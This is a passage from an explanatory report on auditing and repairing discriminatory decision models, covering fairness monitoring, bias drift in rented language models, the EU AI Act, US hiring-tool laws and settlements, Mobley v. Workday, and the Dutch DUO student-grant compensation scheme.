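Vadlamani and colleagues propose that the institution treat fairness as a limit and continuously check that the model stays within it, allowing for uncertainty in the data and for outcomes that arrive late or never. Selection rates are available at once, so a sudden change in them can be an early warning. Error rates take longer because the agency must wait for investigations to finish.

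Frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms. If a fair model is given 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one during the year. Dividing the 5% level by 12 keeps the yearly risk below 5% and raises the *z* needed for an alarm from 1.96 to about 2.9. But a real disparity then has to be larger, or last longer, to trigger the alarm. A written stopping rule could have two levels. A *z* above 1.96 would require staff to review more cases within a month, while a *z* above 2.9 together with a gap above the agreed margin would require them to suspend the model immediately.

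Monitoring should track people through the whole process, since a fair score can still lead to unequal treatment if staff respond to it differently for different groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in actual use are scarce. It examines five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, looking for disparities between groups, at successive stages of recruitment and over time. Few institutions could run an audit on that scale every year, but most could record the model's score, the staff member's decision and the final outcome for each case, so an auditor could later see where a disparity arises.

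The institution should audit the model again after any update to the model, its threshold, its features or its prompt. If it rents a language model, it may not know when the provider has updated it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study repeated the audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, although its name in the provider's system had not changed. When providers replaced older models, the new ones had the same bias, but its size and form differed.

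Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models, recording the version behind every response, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Auditing a class helps identify which biases to look for, but the size of the bias varied so much that the version in use still needs its own test. To catch unannounced changes, a customer can also send the model the same few hundred counterfactual pairs every week and investigate if the answers shift more than they normally do between runs.

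Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. An employer with no notice cannot finish a silent run and a pilot before the new version starts scoring applicants. The employer's contract should let it stay on the old version until the new one passes. If the provider won't agree to that, the employer needs recruiters who can take over the scoring on the day of the change.

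## Legal duties, legal limits and redress

An institution with a discriminatory model faces three separate legal questions: whether it must repair the model, which repairs the law forbids, and what it owes the people the old model harmed. An employer could retrain its hiring model promptly but break the law by giving women and men different cut-off scores. It could also make a lawful repair and still owe compensation to applicants the old model harmed.

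Ordinary discrimination law applies whether a person or a model makes a decision, so an institution takes a legal risk if it keeps using a model after an audit has confirmed an unlawful disparity. Newer AI laws mostly add duties to look for bias, document it and tell people about the system.

### The EU's duties to check data and correct faults

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants, score people's credit or assess claims for public benefits. Article 10 covers the data these systems use. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the provider, usually the developer, must state what the data are supposed to measure, examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures against those biases and identify gaps in the data. A provider that used medical cost as a label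 for illness would have to write that assumption down, which might lead someone to question it. But the article sets no measure of fairness and no maximum gap between groups, so two developers could follow it and reach very different results.

*Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information* (ai-act-law.eu) covers systems already on the market. A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the institutions that use the system. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause at once.

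Neither article applies yet. The duties for hiring, credit and benefits were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them.

| System | When Articles 10 and 20 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
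| Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even without a design change |

The exemption for older systems could discourage repairs. A private employer that starts using a screener in November 2027 might avoid Article 10 for years by leaving the design alone. If it later retrains the screener with a new label and new features, a regulator could treat that as a significant change, which would end the exemption. The employer would still be foolish to leave a discriminatory model in place, since the exemption does not protect it from ordinary discrimination law.

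A customer that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system can also become its provider, with all the provider's duties. In that case, the amended Act requires the original vendor to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the customer access for testing. This would help an employer that retrains a model it bought. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the employer should check the contract before retraining.

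### City and state rules in the US

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although the published figure may help someone sue under another law.

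Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had trouble detecting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). An employer that ignores the law completely may therefore be harder to catch than one that publishes an incomplete audit. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect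 employees.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

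Companies will have to notify people before such decisions and explain unfavorable ones within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). People will be able to correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The right to correct information also does little about a disparity that arises from accurate data, such as when a model penalizes applicants for real gaps in employment.

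California relies more on its existing civil rights law. Employment regulations in force since October 1, 2025 confirm that this law covers automated decisions and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They also make anti-bias testing relevant to discrimination claims, including how recent and thorough the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that audits and repairs its model can use that record in its defense, but if it finds a disparity and does nothing, the claimant can use the finding as evidence. Starting January 1, 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people about automated tools used for decisions such as hiring and lending.

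### Repairs that regulators have imposed

Regulators can order more specific changes when they settle a case. Three US examples show how different those changes can be.

| | Rite Aid, 2023 | Meta, 2022 | Earnest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Federal Trade Commission | Justice Department | Massachusetts attorney general |
| Alleged harm | Face matching falsely flagged shoppers, more often in mainly black and Asian areas | Facebook showed housing ads to people partly according to race and sex | A student lender's model put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage |
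| What had to stop | Facial recognition for security, for five years | A tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's customers | Two rules for scoring or rejecting applicants |
| What had to change | Delete the photos and any models built from them | Build and test a new delivery system | Test models regularly and keep written controls |
| Payment | None | $115,054 | $2.5 million |

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition software to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission said that staff acting on the software's alerts had followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The commission brought the case under consumer protection law, so it did not have to prove a violation of civil rights law. An order to delete a model is appropriate when the company had no reliable way to use it. Deletion also stops the company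 from keeping what it gained from badly collected data. But deletion leaves nothing to retrain, and the Rite Aid order did not compensate the people wrongly accused.

The Meta settlement instead set numerical targets. When enough people have seen a housing ad, the new system compares the mix of viewers by sex and estimated race with the mix of everyone eligible to see it. It then adjusts the ad's bids for space to bring the two mixes closer. If half the eligible audience are women but women receive 62% of the views, the variance is 12 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance to 10 points or less for sex on 91.7% of covered ads and for estimated race on 81.0%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the figures and reported that Meta met the targets.

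That result shows that the system did what the settlement required, but the settlement required less than it might seem. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system by buying ads and found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The target also counts views instead of individuals, and Meta could meet it by showing ads to fewer people in the better-served group. A regulator that sets such a target could prevent this levelling down by also requiring that ads reach no fewer people than before.

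Earnest's case most closely resembles the repair an ordinary lender would make. Its model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which Massachusetts treated as a proxy that penalized black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It agreed to stop both practices without admitting wrongdoing. It must also keep an inventory of its models, maintain an oversight team, and report to the attorney general. Other lenders can copy these controls, but the settlement does not show how much the disparity fell.

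### When the repair treats people by race or sex

A repair can be disparate treatment if it makes decisions about people depend on a protected characteristic. US law is clearest about employment tests. Since 1991 a federal statute has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If the invented screener counts as such a test, its owner cannot lower the threshold for group B alone, even to make the error rates equal.

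The law on retraining is much less settled. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose after New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates had scored high enough for promotion. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer that makes a race-based decision to avoid disparate impact needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A statistical disparity alone was not enough, because the exam might have been job-related and the city might have had no better alternative.

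Opponents of race-aware retraining can argue that it does the same thing inside the software. Reweighing gives a qualified person's record less weight if the person belongs to group A, and a model trained on those weights may reject someone the old model would have recommended. Opponents can also cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions. The decision suggests the court would be suspicious of any method that helps one race at the expense of another, although it did not concern employment or software.

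Defenders reply that nobody is entitled to a score from a faulty model. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that taking race into account while building a model is not necessarily disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, candidates had studied for an exam and lost results they had earned. In the same judgment, the Court expressly allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. On this view, a model that scores every new applicant by the same rule, without using anyone's race as an input, is a better-designed test.

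The defenders have the better argument when the repair makes the scores more accurate, for example by correcting labels that recruiters marked unfairly. Their argument is weaker when the recorded gap is real and the developer uses weights to hide it. Besides its technical use, the data audit provides legal evidence of which situation the employer is in. The ratings below apply this reasoning to a US employer and are judgments about risk, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on retraining.

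| Repair | Use of race or sex | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or replace a bad label | Finding the fault | Low |
| Collect records from a missing group | Deciding where more data are needed | Fairly low |
| Choose the least discriminatory of several accurate models | Comparing finished models | Fairly low, but disputed |
| Reweighing or a fairness penalty | Setting how training examples count | Disputed, and higher if the gap is real |
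| Changing labels by formula | Deciding whose past results to alter | High |
| Separate thresholds | Deciding new applicants' cases | Very high |

Employers also need to look for discrimination against majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. Several of the language models in the hiring audits described earlier favored black or female candidates, so an employer that tests only for bias against minorities could miss a disparity that a white or male applicant could sue over.

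### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped pushing companies to repair disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an executive order on April 23, 2025, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate disparate impact from their enforcement of civil rights law. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of AI hiring tools. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal funds. The attack on the four-fifths guidelines, described earlier, followed in 2026.

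Supporters of the retreat from disparate-impact liability argue that it pushes employers to use quotas or discard useful tests, as New Haven did. This concern is serious, especially if a company treats any gap between groups as proof of discrimination. But the legal test lets an employer defend a practice that is necessary for the job, and removing the liability altogether would leave people with little protection from a bad proxy that nobody chose on purpose.

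An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws, and Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the order. For institutions, the order mainly changes who is likely to bring a case. A company that stops auditing because the EEOC is less likely to sue may have no evidence to defend itself against a private claimant or a later administration.

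### Sensitive data in Europe

European data protection law forbids institutions from processing data about race, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, but they may need such data to detect discrimination. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so audits of those characteristics are easier to justify.

The 2026 amendments widen the exception for work on bias. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose. A new Article 4a extends the permission to institutions that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It took effect in July 2026, so developers can use such data to correct bias now, more than a year before Article 10 applies to hiring systems. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January that such processing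 remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that condition.

An institution must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must restrict access, use pseudonyms or similar protection, document why it needs the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. It may not transmit the data to other parties or give them access.

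These safeguards are sensible, because a leaked list of applicants' ethnicities could do great harm, but they make repeated testing harder. The bias in Amsterdam's model appeared to reverse during the pilot, after internal tests had suggested that the repair worked. An institution that had deleted its group data after those tests would have to collect them again. The ban on access by others may also prevent outside researchers from receiving applicants' scores and self-reported race, as they did in the pymetrics study. The auditor could instead send code for the institution to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam, and a regulator could attend to check that nobody alters the results.

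### Mobley v. Workday

The most important pending US case concerns whether the company that sells a hiring tool can be liable alongside the employer that uses it. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software company, in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him. They allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

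The court allowed the disparate-impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Workday argues that it only supplies software. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people aged 40 or over join the age claim. Workday argued in January that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

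Judge Rita Lin increased Workday's possible liability on June 22, 2026, when she let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she did so because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and operates its screening tools from California. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the ruling allows nationwide claims. A vendor based in California may therefore have to answer under that state's law to applicants who live elsewhere.

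BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have since asked to bring their claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the proposed classes cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, that each employer configures the tools and makes its own decisions, and that there is no evidence the AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

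Workday compares 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that did not, and argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants got interviews with the feature on and off. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data handed over in the case contain no ages. The missing ages may make the claim harder to prove, but they also leave Workday without an obvious way to show from the same data that older applicants did equally well.

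Vendors should act on this case before a final judgment. A contract that leaves every decision to the customer may not prevent a lawsuit, particularly if the software in practice decides whom recruiters see. Vendors need records of which version and feature scored each applicant, which settings the employer chose and what happened next. Vendors and customers should also agree on who will test for disparities and who can switch a feature off. If the judge rejects the class action, individuals could still sue, but many would find it too expensive, and it would be harder to prove that a tool harmed people across many employers.

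### The Dutch student-grant checks

Retraining changes only future decisions. People the old model wrongly rejected or flagged stay that way unless the institution finds them. The Netherlands has gone unusually far to find them after its student finance agency, DUO, discriminated in its checks on grants.

Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who only pretended to have moved out. The Dutch education minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), describes how DUO chose whom to check. A formula gave students risk points for their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Staff then picked students from the resulting list for a home visit by an outside firm. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the address, it reclaimed the money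 and could add a fine.

The formula did not use ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. Staff made the disparity worse by selecting these students for visits six times as often. Random checks from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. DUO had those results for years without evaluating its process properly. The minister at the time stopped the selection in June 2023, immediately after journalists reported the pattern, and DUO switched to random checks.

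DUO lacked data on students' origins, so researchers later measured the disparity using figures from the national statistics office. To repay students, the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment order that followed from the risk-based selection between 2012 and June 2023, without trying to work out which students DUO had visited because of their background. DUO could identify the fines and orders from its own records of checks.

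The reasoning was mainly legal. A court had ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a home visit was inadmissible because the selection for the visit was discriminatory. Without that evidence, DUO could not show that the student had broken the rules, and it could not find out years later where someone had lived. About 80 cases were still open, but the minister expected courts to reach the same conclusion in closed ones, since the proof of discrimination had not been available when those students could have appealed. Acting without waiting for requests would also be cheaper.

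The reversals cover about 10,000 students and were expected to cost just over €47 million, an average of about €4,700 per student, plus €14 million for administration. DUO began them in September 2025. In April 2026, a later education minister accepted that the state was also liable for the harm its decisions had caused and announced compensation on top of the repayments (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026).

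| Students | Number | Offer | How DUO reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited, but not fined or ordered to repay | About 12,000 | €500 | DUO contacts them |
| Visited, then fined or ordered to repay | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment | DUO contacts them |
| Visited in trials from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same amounts, depending on the outcome | They must come forward |

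The government has set aside €80 million for this compensation, about half of it for running the scheme, including €4 million for independent legal help. Individual assessments would be fairer to someone who dropped out or became ill because of a large debt, but they require proof and can pay less than €2,000. Legal help is important because students who choose an individual assessment permanently lose the standard offer, and those who accept the standard offer give up further claims. DUO aims to finish in 2030, about 21 years after the first trials.

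The main objection, which both ministers acknowledged, is that some of the money will go to students who really did cheat. In the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026) accepted that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation but called part of the plan unjust. The objection has more force against the extra €2,000 than against the refunds, because a state that cannot lawfully prove fraud should not keep the fine. But requiring students to prove where they lived a decade ago would have denied money to many innocent people. Because DUO caused the lack of usable evidence, it is reasonable for the state to bear the cost of the uncertainty.

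### A notice and reopening procedure

Unlike DUO, other institutions can often decide old cases again. Suppose the employer in the invented example repairs its screener so that both groups have the same error rates. Among its 10,000 past applicants, the new version would recommend at least 360 people from group B whom the old one rejected, and about 160 of them are qualified. The employer cannot tell from the scores which ones are qualified, so it should have recruiters review everyone newly recommended. It should also rescore the rejected applicants from group A, because the new version will probably recommend some of them too, and limiting the review to one group could itself be disparate treatment.

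The jobs may be filled by then. The employer can still offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy, and compensation where the law requires it or the loss is clear. A bank can reconsider a loan application more easily, although it should use the applicant's finances at the time of the original decision as well as today's. Otherwise, someone who got into financial difficulty because of the refusal could be refused again for that reason.

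The Dutch case and the US rules suggest what a workable procedure needs.

| Element | What the institution should do | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Keep inputs, scores, model versions and outcomes, with strict limits on access | Nobody can identify the people affected, as with DUO's early trials |
| Scope | List everyone the faulty version scored, including people staff rejected after seeing its score | The review covers only those who complained |
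| Notice | Explain the decision, the fault, the period and the available remedies in plain language | People do not know that a model was involved |
| Burden of proof | Redo the decision if possible, and reverse it if the evidence is unlawful or gone | People have to prove facts that only the institution recorded |
| Review | Use staff who did not make the first decision and cannot see the old score | The reviewer repeats the original mistake |
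| Remedy | Correct the record, repay money and offer a standard sum or an individual assessment | Small claims cost more to assess than they are worth |
| Appeal | Pay for independent advice and let an outside body settle disputes | The institution judges its own liability |
| Deadlines | Set dates for contact, decision and payment, and publish progress | Redress takes longer than the original harm |

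DUO is handling compensation itself, although students doubt that it can be objective. The minister argued that handling compensation and refunds together would give students one answer instead of two. This is a good reason to let DUO calculate and pay standard amounts, but a weaker reason to let it decide disputed individual claims, where an independent decision would be more credible.

A company's lawyers may advise against sending notices because each one could prompt a lawsuit. That risk is real, especially in the US, where a rejected applicant usually has only 180 or 300 days to file a federal employment charge and, without a notice, might never learn of the claim. But staying silent while the deadline runs is unfair to the applicant, and if the disparity comes out later, a record of concealment will make the company's position worse. The company can agree not to count the time before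 the notice against the applicant, and offer a quick review in the same letter. It should also correct any rejection or fraud flag it has shared with other organizations, because their models may still be using it.
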